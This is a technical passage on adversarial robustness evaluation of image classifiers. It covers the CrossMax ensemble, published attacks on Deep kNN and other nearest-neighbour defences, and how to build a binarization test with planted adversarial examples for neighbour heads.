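A second attack, based on APGD, reduced accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. Counting only images that survived both attacks, accuracy was 10.9% and 13.6%. These figures come from the corrected re-evaluation. The lower accuracies in the first version are invalid because of the bug in its attack, which Fort himself discovered.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released their strongest models, including those with adversarial training, and Zhang and colleagues did not attack them. The results therefore don't give a robust accuracy for the models behind the 72% and 78% figures. But they remove most of the reason to trust those figures, because the evaluations relied on AutoAttack, which overestimated the released version's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 50 percentage points.

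As another argument for robustness, Fort and Lakshminarayanan noted that attacks on their model produced changes that people could recognise, such as features of the target class. They hypothesised that a model with this property would also be robust. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their own adversarial perturbations were recognisable too, yet the model had little robustness.

### When unanimous heads produce a tie

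A small worked example, not taken from a published test, shows what CrossMax would mean for a binarization test. Zhang and colleagues reduced the defence to two classes for their test, but omit many details and don't say how they handled CrossMax.

With two classes, a head's margin is its logit for the right class minus its logit for the wrong one, so the head is right when its margin is positive. If three heads have margins of 2, 3 and 5, the first step of CrossMax gives the right class 0, 0 and 0 and the wrong class −2, −3 and −5. The second step leaves the right class unchanged and adds 2 to the wrong class's values, because their maximum is −2, which makes them 0, −1 and −3. The medians are then 0 and −1, so the right class wins by 1.

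| Margins of the three heads | Right class after step 2 | Wrong class after step 2 | Lead with the median | Lead with the third-highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −1, −3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, −3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, 2, 2 | −1, 0, 0 | 0, −2, −2 | 2 | 1 |

In the second row, with margins of 2, 2 and 5, all three heads are right but the medians tie. In the fourth row, one head is wrong but the right class still wins by 2. A tester who checked each head separately would wrongly accept the second row and wrongly reject the fourth. For CrossMax, as for the tanh decoder, testers have to check for perfect accuracy on the combined output.

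Taking the third-highest value removes the tie in the second row but not in the third, where all the margins are equal. A common way of fitting the heads produces equal margins. A maximum-margin classifier, such as a hard-margin support vector machine, is usually scaled so that the closest training point on each side has a score of exactly 1 or −1. If there is only one planted example, it is always the closest point on its side, so every head would give it the same margin. CrossMax would then produce a tie on the one image it must misclassify for the test to work.

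Rescaling each head to the range of the original head on its layer would usually break the tie, because the ranges differ between layers. The tester should still confirm that the planted class wins by a clear amount, and should apply the same rule to the attack's results. Otherwise, software may break a tie in favour of either class and count a success that no head supports.

The calculation also suggests why the gradient of CrossMax can mislead an attack. When all three heads are right, the lead with the median is the middle margin minus the smallest. An attack can therefore reduce the lead by increasing the smallest margin, which makes the least confident head more certain of the right answer. Changing the margins from 2, 3 and 5 to 3, 3 and 5 reduces the lead from 1 to 0 but brings no head closer to an error. To make the wrong class win, the attack has to make at least two of the heads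 wrong. A mean doesn't mislead an attack in this way, because its lead falls only when the sum of the margins falls.

A binarization test for this defence therefore has to keep CrossMax in the replacement head, because using a mean instead would remove the obstacle that hindered the original attack.

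## Attacks on k-nearest-neighbour heads

An attacker facing CrossMax could drop the combining rule during the attack and average the linear heads, which still had gradients. A k-nearest-neighbour head has no linear heads, so the attacker must replace the neighbours' vote with a smooth function, and a poor choice makes the classifier look more robust than it is. When the head uses only one neighbour, chosen by comparing pixels, an exact solver can find the nearest adversarial example, which shows how far other attacks are from the optimum.

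### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel take an ordinary trained network and, without changing its weights, record the output of every layer for every training image. To classify a new image, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (Deep kNN) searches at each layer for the 75 training images with the most similar outputs, measured by cosine similarity, and collects their labels as votes. The network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has four layers, so each image receives 300 votes.

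For an input x and each candidate class j, Deep kNN counts the neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j. This count is the nonconformity α(x, j). To judge whether a count is unusual, Papernot and McDaniel set aside 750 labelled images as a calibration set and compute α for each one with its true label. The p-value of class j is the share of calibration images whose α is at least as large as α(x, j). Deep kNN predicts the class with the highest p-value and reports that p-value as the prediction's credibility.

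Suppose an image gets 270 votes for "4", 20 for "9" and 10 for "7". Then α is 30 for "4" and 280 for "9". If 60 of the 750 calibration images have 30 or more dissenting neighbours, the credibility of "4" is 60/750, or 0.08. The score is low even though 90% of the neighbours agree, because most clean digits have neighbours that agree almost completely.

A class with more votes never has a lower p-value, so apart from ties the prediction is the class with the most votes across all the layers. Papernot and McDaniel expected credibility to expose adversarial examples, because a small change that causes an error at the last layer should still leave many neighbours at earlier layers with the right label. Accuracy on clean images was close to that of the network alone, at 99.1% against 99.2% on MNIST and 90.9% against 90.6% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

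### The first evaluation

Papernot and McDaniel first attacked the network through its ordinary softmax output, ignoring the neighbours, and then gave the altered images to Deep kNN. An evaluator can use this surrogate method to run AutoAttack on a head without gradients. FGSM is a one-step attack, BIM is essentially PGD started from the clean image, and the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that fools the network. For FGSM and BIM, ε was 0.25 on MNIST and 0.05 on SVHN. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

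| Attack on the network | MNIST, network | MNIST, Deep kNN | SVHN, network | SVHN, Deep kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.1 | 54.9 | 9.3 | 28.6 |
| BIM | 0.7 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.7 | 94.4 | 4.7 | 80.5 |

Most BIM images fool the neighbour head, but the Carlini–Wagner images, which like FAB's lie just across the linear head's boundary, rarely do. The choice of attack therefore matters more with a surrogate than on the network itself, where BIM and Carlini–Wagner did equally well.

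Papernot and McDaniel also designed an adaptive attack. It finds the image from another class whose first-layer output is closest to that of the image under attack, then alters the attacked image to bring the two outputs closer together. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images at ε = 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN images at ε = 0.1. Many of the successful images looked ambiguous or had turned into the other digit. Papernot and McDaniel took this as a sign that an attacker must change an image's meaning to fool Deep kNN.

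The published MNIST figures already show that this adaptive attack was weak. It failed on about 80% of images at ε = 0.3, while BIM, which did not use the neighbours, reduced accuracy to 16.8% at ε = 0.25. An attack that used the neighbours and allowed larger perturbations should have done at least as well. Papernot and McDaniel relied on low credibility scores to flag the BIM images, so their case for robustness depended more on those scores than on the predictions.

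### Why the vote has no useful gradient

For a single layer, let d_i be the distance from the image's features to stored example i, and let η be the distance to the k-th nearest example. The number of votes for class c is

votes_c = Σ_{i: y_i = c} H(η − d_i),

where y_i is the label of example i and H is a step function, equal to 1 when its argument is zero or more and 0 otherwise. Vote counts give AutoAttack no gradient because H is flat on both sides of its jump.

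Summing over several layers gives another step function. The p-value is also a step function, because it depends only on how many calibration scores are at least as large as the image's own score. An attacker therefore gets no gradient from the prediction or the credibility.

Deep kNN speeds up its search with locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts similar vectors into the same bins so that the search compares an input only with vectors that share a bin with it. The search can therefore miss a true neighbour, so an attacker who optimises against exact distances should test the finished image with the defender's own search.

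The distances have gradients, which pass through the extractor to the pixels. Attacks on neighbour heads differ mainly in how they turn distances into a loss.

### A sigmoid in place of the threshold

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, replaced the step with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. Their attack chooses a set of guide samples x_i from the training images and looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

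Σ_λ Σ_i w_i · σ( ‖f_λ(x_i) − f_λ(x + δ)‖ − η_λ ), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−4t)).

Here f_λ is the output of layer λ. The weight w_i is 1 for guide samples from the wrong class, which the attack moves the input towards, and −1 for guide samples from the right class, which it moves the input away from. The threshold η_λ is the average distance from a training image to its k-th nearest neighbour. Sitawarin and Wagner compute it only once, because a new neighbour search at every step would be slow.

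In their experiments, all the guide samples came from one wrong class. They picked the class whose average image was closest to the image under attack, and used the 75 members of that class with the closest first-layer outputs.

The sigmoid concentrates the attack on examples near the threshold:

| Distance minus threshold | σ | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
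| 1 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.000000008 |

A guide sample well inside the threshold already has its vote, so bringing it closer gains little. A loss that added up squared distances would keep reducing its distance anyway. But the last row shows that if the guide samples start far outside the threshold, the sigmoid flattens out and the attack loses its gradient, much as it does with a saturated softmax. This is less of a risk in Deep kNN than in a search over raw pixels, because Deep kNN compares vectors scaled to length 1, which are never more than 2 apart.

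Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt Deep kNN for MNIST and compared their attack with Papernot and McDaniel's. The distances and credibilities in the table are averages over successful adversarial examples. Distances are in ℓ2, the straight-line distance.

| Attack | Limit | Accuracy (%) | Mean ℓ2 distance | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and McDaniel | ℓ∞, 0.2 | 88.91 | 2.660 | 0.08 |
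| Sitawarin and Wagner | ℓ∞, 0.2 | 17.44 | 3.476 | 0.10 |
| Papernot and McDaniel | ℓ2, about 3.5 | 50.04 | 3.435 | 0.14 |
| Sitawarin and Wagner | ℓ2, about 3.5 | 0.59 | 3.375 | 0.38 |
| Papernot and McDaniel | Penalty on ℓ2 only | 16.02 | 3.459 | 0.02 |
| Sitawarin and Wagner | Penalty on ℓ2 only | 0.00 | 2.164 | 0.05 |

At ε = 0.3 under ℓ∞, the new attack reduced accuracy to zero. Sitawarin and Wagner think the earlier attack's objective was stricter than necessary. That attack tried to match a single guide image at the first layer, which was meant to make the later layers match too, but an attacker only needs enough neighbours of the wrong class.

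In one attack, Deep kNN classified an image of a six as a five. Most of the image's neighbours at the first layer still had the right label, but nearly all of those at the last layer had the wrong one. Even if all 75 neighbours at the first layer had the right label, the wrong label could still win by 225 votes to 75. An attacker therefore does not need to fool every layer, even though Deep kNN searches them all, but the dissenting votes do lower the prediction's credibility.

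The same method was much less effective against a plain neighbour classifier that compares pixels, lowering accuracy only from 95.74% to 85.14% with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2. Sitawarin and Wagner suggested that 0.2 might be too small, or that ℓ∞ might be the wrong constraint for a head that measures Euclidean distance. Comparing attacks can't show whether such a head is robust or the attack is weak.

### An exact attack for a single neighbour

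Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, found the nearest adversarial example exactly for classifiers that divide the input space into flat-sided regions and give one answer in each. A head with k = 1 that compares raw inputs is of this kind. Each stored image x_j has a region, called its Voronoi cell, containing every input z that is closer to x_j than to any other stored image. For each other stored image x_i this requires

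2(x_i − x_j) · z ≤ ‖x_i‖² − ‖x_j‖².

A point lies in a stored image's cell if it is closer to that image than to any other stored image. With n stored images, this gives n − 1 linear conditions per cell, each of the same form as the condition that separates two class prototypes. For every stored image of a wrong class, the solver finds the point in its cell closest to the clean image. Minimising a squared distance under linear conditions is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves exactly. Under ℓ∞ it becomes a linear programme. The closest of these points is the nearest adversarial example, up to a tie on the boundary.

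Suppose the only stored examples are a cat at (0, 0) and dogs at (4, 0) and (0, 7), and the clean input is (1, 2), which is closest to the cat. The first dog's cell consists of the points z with z₁ at least 2 that are at least as close to this dog as to the other. Its closest point to the input is (2, 2), at distance 1. In the second dog's cell, z₂ is at least 3.5, and the closest point is (1, 3.5), at distance 1.5. The nearest adversarial example is therefore (2, 2).

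A method that needs less computation moves the input in a straight line towards each dog until the prediction changes. Sitawarin and Wagner described this in 2019 as optimal for k = 1, but in the example it reaches the first dog's cell at about (2, 1.33), a distance of 1.20. Li, Chen and colleagues also pointed out in *AdvKNN* (2019) that the smallest perturbation need not lie on a line between two points.

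The exact solver also guarantees that the ε-ball contains no adversarial example if the nearest one is further away than ε. The evaluator can therefore compute true robustness for this head instead of an upper bound.

Larger values of k defeat the method because a cell now belongs to a set of k neighbours. A reference set of n images has up to n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sets, and each cell has up to k(n − k) conditions. With 1,000 stored images in each of two classes, the numbers grow like this:

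| k | Possible cells | Conditions per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,999 |
| 3 | 1.3 billion | 5,991 |
| 5 | 265 trillion | 9,975 |

Half of these cells have a majority for the wrong class. At one second per quadratic programme, trying them all for k = 3 would take about 21 years per image. Many of the cells are empty, but the solver can't identify those in advance.

Yang and colleagues therefore proposed an approximate version that tries only the cells containing the 50 nearest training images of other classes. An attack can instead start in the clean image's own cell and explore outwards in order of distance, stopping at the first cell with a different predicted class. This is still exact and may visit only a small part of the space, but in hundreds of dimensions a cell can border thousands of others.

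### Checking gradient attacks against the exact answer

The exact solver finds the classifier's nearest adversarial example, so an attack can be checked against it without planting one. For images of the digits 1 and 7, reduced to 25 features, Yang and colleagues found a mean ℓ∞ distance of 0.070 with the exact solver. Earlier attacks gave larger distances. An attack that moves towards the centre of the nearest wrong-class examples gave 0.161, a black-box attack gave 0.251, and PGD on a smooth approximation of the neighbour rule gave 0.262, overestimating the distance almost fourfold.

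In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) applied the same check to their own attack and to an improved version of it. They used full-size images of the digits 3 and 5, with 1,000 stored examples of each. A smaller distance means a better attack.

| k | Attack | Mean ℓ2 distance | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yang and colleagues, exact | 2.4753 | 30 hours |
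| 1 | Yang and colleagues, approximate | 2.4753 | 2 hours |
| 1 | Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019 | 3.4337 | 1 minute |
| 1 | Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020 | 2.7475 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | Yang and colleagues, approximate | 2.9857 | 11 hours |
| 3 | Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019 | 3.9132 | 1 minute |
| 3 | Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020 | 2.9671 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | Yang and colleagues, approximate | 3.2473 | 44 hours |
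| 5 | Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019 | 3.9757 | 1 minute |
| 5 | Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020 | 3.0913 | 5 minutes |

For k = 1, the 2019 attack overestimated the mean distance by 39% and the 2020 attack by 11%. For k = 3 and k = 5, there is no exact answer to compare with. The 2020 attack did slightly better than the approximate solver at these values, so the solver was no longer finding the best examples. Both may still be far from the optimum.

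The improvement came from several changes to the 2019 attack. That attack fixed its threshold and guide samples at the start, so they became less accurate as the image moved. The new attack recomputes both every 20 steps, using the current distance to the k-th neighbour as the threshold. It takes half of its guide samples from the correct class and pushes them out of the neighbourhood while pulling the others in.

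A hinge replaces the sigmoid. For each guide sample, the loss is now

max( w_i (d_i² − η²) + Δ, 0 ),

where Δ is a tiny positive number that prevents ties. For a wrong-class sample outside the threshold, the gradient with respect to the features grows with the distance instead of vanishing. Once the sample is inside, its loss is zero and the attack stops pulling on it. A separate term penalises the size of the perturbation. With k = 3 and four guide samples, a loss of zero means that two wrong-class samples are among the three nearest neighbours and the head's answer has changed.

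The last important change is to start the search from the nearest few training images of other classes (three in this comparison) as well as from the clean image. From those training images, the attack works back towards the clean image. Sitawarin and Wagner added these starting points because attacks on neighbour heads with a neural extractor sometimes got stuck and failed to find an adversarial example, which they describe as a mild case of gradient obfuscation.

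The quadratic programme used in the exact check does not apply to a neural extractor, because conditions that are linear in feature space are no longer linear in the pixels. It would still apply to a linear extractor. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so an exact attack on it is conceivable, but the solver would have to consider combinations of linear pieces and cells. The check also covers only k = 1, where there is no vote to approximate, so an attack that does well on it could still handle a vote among 75 neighbours badly.

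### Neighbour defences under the stronger attack

Sitawarin and Wagner then tested three defences that search for neighbours among a network's features. The first was Deep kNN, and the second was a single-layer version that uses only the last convolutional layer and k = 5. The third, by Dubey and colleagues, pools features from several layers, compresses them to 64 numbers and averages the outputs recorded for the 50 nearest neighbours. If the neighbours are weighted equally, this average is also constant until a neighbour changes. If the weights depended on distance, the average would vary smoothly while the neighbours stayed the same, but it could still jump when one neighbour replaced another.

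Each defence used either a normally trained network or one trained adversarially against ℓ2 changes of up to 3. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distance for 100 MNIST images that the defence classified correctly before the attack. The attack on the two networks that don't use nearest neighbours is Carlini–Wagner.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | 2019 attack | 2020 attack | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
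| Normal network | 98.78 | – | – | 1.3970 |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.47 | – | – | 2.8263 |
| Neighbours of raw pixels, k = 5 | 96.71 | 3.3185 | 2.1869 | – |
| Deep kNN, normal | 98.77 | 1.9933 | 1.7539 | – |
| Deep kNN, adversarially trained | 97.73 | 2.6792 | 2.4632 | – |
| Single-layer, normal | 99.10 | 2.0964 | 1.5184 | – |
| Single-layer, adversarially trained | 98.71 | 2.9345 | 2.2992 | – |
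| Dubey and colleagues, normal | 98.38 | 2.0057 | 1.2606 | – |
| Dubey and colleagues, adversarially trained | 96.80 | 2.6985 | 2.3979 | – |

Two of the neighbour models seemed more robust than the adversarially trained network under the 2019 attack (3.3185 and 2.9345, against 2.8263), but none did under the 2020 attack. Under the 2020 attack, the defence of Dubey and colleagues on a normal network scored lower than the undefended network. For the raw-pixel head and the two single-layer models, the 2019 attack also found no adversarial example for 3% to 6% of the images, while the 2020 attack found one for every image.

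The comparison between types of head isn't entirely fair, because the linear heads and the neighbour heads were tested with different attacks. Each distance is an upper bound, so a better attack on the adversarially trained network could bring its distance close to the others. The drop from the 2019 column to the 2020 column doesn't have this problem, since only the attack changed.

Dubey and colleagues developed their defence for ImageNet, with a web-scale collection of images. Sitawarin and Wagner tested only an MNIST version of it, and say they can't conclude that the original fails.

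### What a credibility threshold catches

To detect adversarial examples, a defender can reject any image whose Deep kNN credibility score is below a threshold. In the 2019 experiments, a threshold of 0.1 rejected most adversarial examples, but 28% of those made at ε = 0.2 and 43% of those made at ε = 0.3 passed. The attack succeeded on about 83% of images at ε = 0.2, so Deep kNN would have accepted a wrong answer on roughly 23% of them. At ε = 0.3 the attack always succeeded, so Deep kNN would have accepted a wrong answer on 43% of images.

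The threshold also lowered accuracy on clean images from 98.83% to 91.15%, which Sitawarin and Wagner consider very low for MNIST. A drop of about this size follows from the way Deep kNN computes credibility. A clean image can have a credibility below a threshold t only if its true class has a p-value below t. Because the calibration images are of the same kind as the clean test images, at most about a fraction t of the clean test images meet this condition. A threshold of 0.1 can therefore reject up to about 10% of clean images, whatever the dataset.

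These attacks did not try to raise credibility, but a real attacker would. In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner changed their attack to accept an adversarial example only when enough neighbours had the wrong label. Requiring at least about 98% agreement, which gives a credibility of at least 0.275, raised the mean ℓ2 distance from 1.7539 to 3.3920. Requiring complete agreement, which gives a credibility of 1, raised it to 4.0323. Changes of this size are clearly visible and contain features of the target digit.

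They concluded that credibility might be a good filter for ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, a more favourable view than they had taken a year earlier, but added that a better attack could prove this wrong. The filter could also reject more than a quarter of clean images at a threshold of 0.275. The distance of 3.3920 comes from an attack that nobody has compared with an exact answer at k = 75.

### Other stand-ins for the vote

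In AdvKNN, Li and colleagues train a fully connected layer on the extractor's features to stand in for the neighbour head. This layer is in effect a surrogate linear head. It learns to predict the share of the neighbours' votes that each class receives, and it is also trained on the class the neighbour head predicts. The attacker then runs FGSM or BIM through the layer.

On MNIST, BIM through the new layer reduced Deep kNN's accuracy to about 6%. Li and colleagues compare this with the 17.44% left by the 2019 sigmoid attack, but that attack used ε = 0.2, while theirs used 0.25, following Papernot and McDaniel. A better comparison is BIM on the original softmax output at the same settings, which left 16.8%. On SVHN, attacking through the new layer instead of the original output lowered accuracy from 17.9% to 10.23%. The new layer made the attack weaker on Fashion-MNIST's clothing pictures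 with a neighbour head on a single layer, where BIM left 5.82% accuracy through the original output and 7.54% through the new layer.

AdvKNN also produced more credible adversarial examples, with a mean credibility of 0.46 at a mean ℓ2 distance of 3.005. In one test, a credibility threshold of 0.5 caught 71.42% of the adversarial examples but rejected 47.54% of clean images. The p-values imply that this threshold should reject at most about 50% of clean images.

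In *ASK*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) moved from digits to CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Their attack finds the K nearest reference images in each class and scores the class by their average similarity to the altered image, divided by a constant. It then maximises cross-entropy over these scores, so every class contributes a gradient even if it has no votes. With cosine similarity, the average over K examples equals the dot product of the image's normalised features and the mean of the examples' normalised features. The attack therefore replaces the k-nearest-neighbour head with a prototype head whose prototypes depend on the image under attack.

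Wang and colleagues report that AdvKNN and an earlier attack by Sitawarin and Wagner both work poorly against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a neighbour head. They report an improvement of at least 13% from their own attack on both datasets. They also used the same kind of loss for training, and report that for neighbour heads on single layers, this improved robustness over ordinary adversarial training by at least 6.9% on CIFAR-10 and 3.5% on Imagenette. These measured gains also depend on the strength of the attacks used to test them.

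The MNIST results are weak evidence of how robust a neighbour head would be on a large pretrained encoder. But a better encoder doesn't remove the zero gradient, which comes from the vote. Updating the guide samples takes more computation with a large reference set, so an evaluator may be tempted to keep them fixed, as in the 2019 attack. No exact solver exists for a deep extractor with many neighbours, so the evaluator can only check for the resulting error by comparing attacks with one another or planting an adversarial example.

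## Rebuilding the binarization test for a k-nearest-neighbour head

Zimmermann and colleagues thought a version of the test for k-nearest-neighbour heads was conceivable, but nobody appears to have published one. The version below is based on elementary geometry and has not been tested experimentally.

The neighbour head they cite as an example comes from *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019). The defence freezes a trained network, stores the features of every training image at a single layer, and classifies an input by a vote among the 75 nearest stored examples, found by exact search with Euclidean distance. Deep kNN uses several layers and adds a credibility score, so the single-layer head is easier to start with.

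### Why a direct copy fails

A neighbour head has no weights to fit, so training it means storing examples. A direct copy of the linear test would store the features of the clean image and 999 inner points with label 0, store the planted example's features with label 1, and keep k at 75.

Suppose the features are the pixel values themselves, the ε-ball is a box, and the planted example is one of its corners. In each of the d pixel values, the corner differs from the clean image by ε, which adds ε² to the squared distance. An inner point takes a random value between −ε and ε from the centre, and its average squared difference from the corner is 4ε²/3. Another random corner has the same value half the time and differs by 2ε the other half, which averages 2ε². For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, the planted example has these neighbours:

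| Stored example | Number stored | Squared distance from the planted example | Votes out of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planted example itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean image | 1 | dε² = 3,072ε² | 1 |
| Inner points | 999 | about 4dε²/3 = 4,096ε² | 73 |
| Other random corners, if added | any | about 2dε² = 6,144ε² | 0 |

The planted example loses by 74 votes to 1. The replacement head must classify every stored point correctly, so the tester would have to skip every image.

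Adding more boundary points with label 1 doesn't help. Another corner would have to match the planted corner in more than two-thirds of the pixel values to be closer to it than a typical inner point is. A random corner matches in about half, and two-thirds is 18 standard deviations above that. So the inner points would cast the remaining votes even if the tester added a million corners.

Most attacks on neighbour heads use the ℓ2 distance, under which the ball is round and nearly all its volume is close to the surface. With a 5% gap, the squared distance from the planted example is about 1.9ε² for the inner points and about 2ε² for other boundary points. The margin is narrower, but the inner points still outvote a single planted example.

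The direct copy works with k = 1, because the planted example is its own nearest neighbour. But reducing k from 75 to 1 would remove the vote, which is the part of the head that an attack has to approximate.

### Storing the planted example 38 times

A majority of 75 is 38, so the tester can store 38 copies of the planted example's features, all with label 1. When the head classifies the planted example, the copies are at distance zero and supply 38 of the 75 votes. The inner class gets the other 37.

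The copies are always equally far from the input, so they enter the neighbourhood together. The head picks the planted class wherever fewer than 38 inner-class examples are closer to the input than the copies. Storing more than 38 copies would raise the planted class's share of the vote without moving the boundary.

This condition is weaker than the convex-hull condition for a linear head. A neighbour head can separate a planted example in the middle of the inner points, as long as its features differ from theirs.

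The tester could instead store 38 different boundary points close together. This would look more like a real reference set, but it would plant 38 adversarial examples instead of one and make the test easier. Copies avoid this because they all represent the same image.

### Setting κ without a bias

A neighbour head has no bias to adjust, so without further changes the stored points determine where the boundary lies. In the pixel example, a point a fraction t of the way from the clean image to the planted corner is at squared distance (1 − t)²dε² from the corner and about (t² + 1/3)dε² from a typical inner point. These distances are equal at t = 1/3, so the boundary is about a third of the way to the corner.

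More stored examples can move it. The tester finds the inner point closest to the planted example and draws a line between the two in feature space. At a fraction 2κ − 1 of the way along this line, the tester stores 38 opposing copies, which have the inner label. The planted copies are at fraction 1, and the midpoint between the two groups is

((2κ − 1) + 1) / 2 = κ.

Before the midpoint, the opposing copies are closer to the input and take 38 votes, so the planted class can get at most 37. Beyond the midpoint, the planted copies are closer and their class wins, unless 38 or more ordinary inner points are even closer. With κ = 0.5 the opposing copies are at the inner point, and with κ = 0.999 they are 99.8% of the way from there to the planted example.

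The features from the earlier cat example show this with k = 3, so a majority is two votes. The clean photograph is at (2, 1), the other inner points are at (1.9, 1.1) and (2.1, 0.9), and the planted example is at (1.6, 1.4). For κ = 0.999, the opposing copies are at (1.6006, 1.3994). The table lists the votes for the planted class first.

| Input | One planted copy | Two planted copies | Two planted and two opposing copies |
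|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 0–3 | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| Either inner point | 0–3 | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| Three-quarters of the way from (1.9, 1.1) to the planted example | 1–2 | 2–1 | 1–2 |
| Planted example | 1–2 | 2–1 | 2–1 |

In the pixel example, the closest inner point is the clean image, and the boundary at κ = 0.999 is the same flat surface that the linear head produced. A random guesser would again need to get at least 3,071 of the 3,072 signs right.

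Deep features may be arranged differently, so the tester has to run the planted example, the clean image and every inner point through the finished head and count the votes. The planted example will have its 38 votes unless inner points share its features exactly. But an inner point on the far side of the planted example from the opposing copies may have the planted copies among its nearest neighbours and be misclassified.

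The tester can correct a misclassified inner point by storing another 38 opposing copies on the line from that point to the planted example, again at fraction 2κ − 1. These copies are closer to the inner point than the planted copies are, so the opposing class gets the majority there. The planted example keeps its own 38 votes however many opposing copies the tester adds. Doing this for all 1,000 inner points would take 38,000 copies, fewer than the 60,000 training images of MNIST. Each extra group can also shrink the planted class's region, which makes the test harder.

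A very large κ can also cause rounding errors. In the pixel example with ε = 8/255 and κ = 0.999, the squared distance between the planted and opposing copies is about 0.000012. Search software often computes squared distances as ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v. For a CIFAR-10 image, ‖u‖² is typically in the hundreds, and adjacent single-precision numbers between 512 and 1,024 are about 0.00006 apart. The computed distances to the two groups can therefore be equal, and the software may break the tie in favour of either class. Subtracting the clean image's features from all the vectors before the search avoids most of this error.

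### An attack that starts from the answer

Some attacks on neighbour heads, such as the 2020 attack by Sitawarin and Wagner, start from stored examples of other classes, with a little random noise added. On a real defence, those examples are usually far outside the ε-ball. In the rebuilt test, the planted example is the only stored example of the other class, so the attack starts at a solution or right next to one.

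A white-box attacker may fairly read the reference set. In their 2019 paper on Deep kNN, Sitawarin and Wagner assume that such an attacker has the training set, which they describe as "in some sense, equivalent to the weights" of other models. But a stored image saves the attack from having to search the ball for an image that moves the features in the right direction. The weights of a linear head only reveal that direction, so the attack still has to do the search.

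Even a crude attack would then get a perfect score. The mean attack, which Sitawarin and Wagner used as a baseline, moves the input in a straight line towards the average training image of another class until the prediction changes. Against a plain neighbour head on MNIST, this took an average ℓ2 change of 8.611, compared with 6.565 for their gradient attack. In the rebuilt test, the average image of the other class is the planted example. The straight line leads to it without leaving the ball, so the mean attack would always succeed.

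One remedy is to store features without their images. The head needs only the features to vote, and the attack can still use them as targets. But the attack then has to work through the extractor to find an image whose features match a target, which is also the main task in attacking the real defence.

An attack that needs starting images can get them from outside the ball. Zimmermann and colleagues did something similar for detectors, supplying reference images at 1.75 times ε. For a neighbour head, the tester would store 38 copies of each reference image's features with the planted label. The tester would also store 38 opposing copies of the features at the point where the line from the clean image to the reference leaves the ball. In pixel space, the boundary between these two groups is at 1.375 times ε, so the reference image adds no adversarial examples inside the ball.

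Withholding images doesn't work for a head that compares raw pixels, because its features are the image. Features from an early layer may also contain enough detail for an attacker to reconstruct the image easily.

The other remedy is to measure the leak by running the attack with no optimisation steps, moving each starting point into the ball if necessary, and recording how often one of them already fools the head. The tester should report this start-only rate beside the R-ASR, the success rate of random guessing. If the R-ASR is 0 and both the start-only rate and the test score are 1, the score is no evidence of how well the attack searches. If the start-only rate is 0.03 and the test score is 0.97, the search must have found most of the adversarial examples.

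Reporting the start-only rate works for any kind of head and leaves the attack unchanged, but it doesn't remove the leak and can miss a partial one. The noise added by the 2020 attack may push the starting point just outside the tiny region that κ = 0.999 leaves, so the start-only rate would be low even though the attack needs to move the point only slightly. A straight-line search from the clean image to each starting point would reveal this. The best option is to withhold the images where possible and report both rates in any case.

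### Further changes for Deep kNN

Deep kNN, the defence of Papernot and McDaniel, has more parts that depend on the reference set.

| Part | Change |
|---|---|
| Reference sets | Store the new examples at every layer, and place the opposing copies separately at each one |
| Cosine distance | Place the opposing copies at fraction 2κ − 1 of the angle instead of the line |
| Approximate search | Count the votes with the defence's own search, which can miss neighbours |
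| Guide samples | Let the attack choose them from the new reference sets, and recompute its distance threshold for each layer |
| Credibility | Recalibrate it for the two new classes |
| Credibility filter | Run regular and inverted tests |

Setting κ at each layer doesn't determine the boundary of the whole classifier, because Deep kNN adds up the votes from all the layers. With four layers and 38 copies, the planted class wins by 152 votes to 148. If an input close to the planted example falls on the wrong side of the boundary at one layer, the planted class still wins by 151 to 149. At two layers the vote is tied, and at three the planted class loses. The tester therefore has to measure the difficulty on the final prediction, using the R-ASR.

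The attack's distance thresholds also need care. The 2019 attack uses the average distance from a training image to its 75th neighbour. Those neighbours are different images in the original reference set, but slightly altered versions of the same image in the new one. The old threshold would probably be so large that every stored example counted as a neighbour.

Credibility causes a bigger problem, because Deep kNN predicts the class with the highest p-value. A narrow majority among the neighbours is rare for ordinary images. In Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 experiments, about six dissenting votes in 300 gave a credibility of only 0.275. With 148 dissenting votes, the planted class would probably have a p-value of zero, and so would the inner class with 152. Papernot and McDaniel say that equal p-values are rare in practice, but here they could occur on the planted image, which the test depends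 on.

Storing 75 copies of the planted example at each layer solves this. The planted example then has no dissenting votes and a p-value of 1, and the boundary at each layer does not move.

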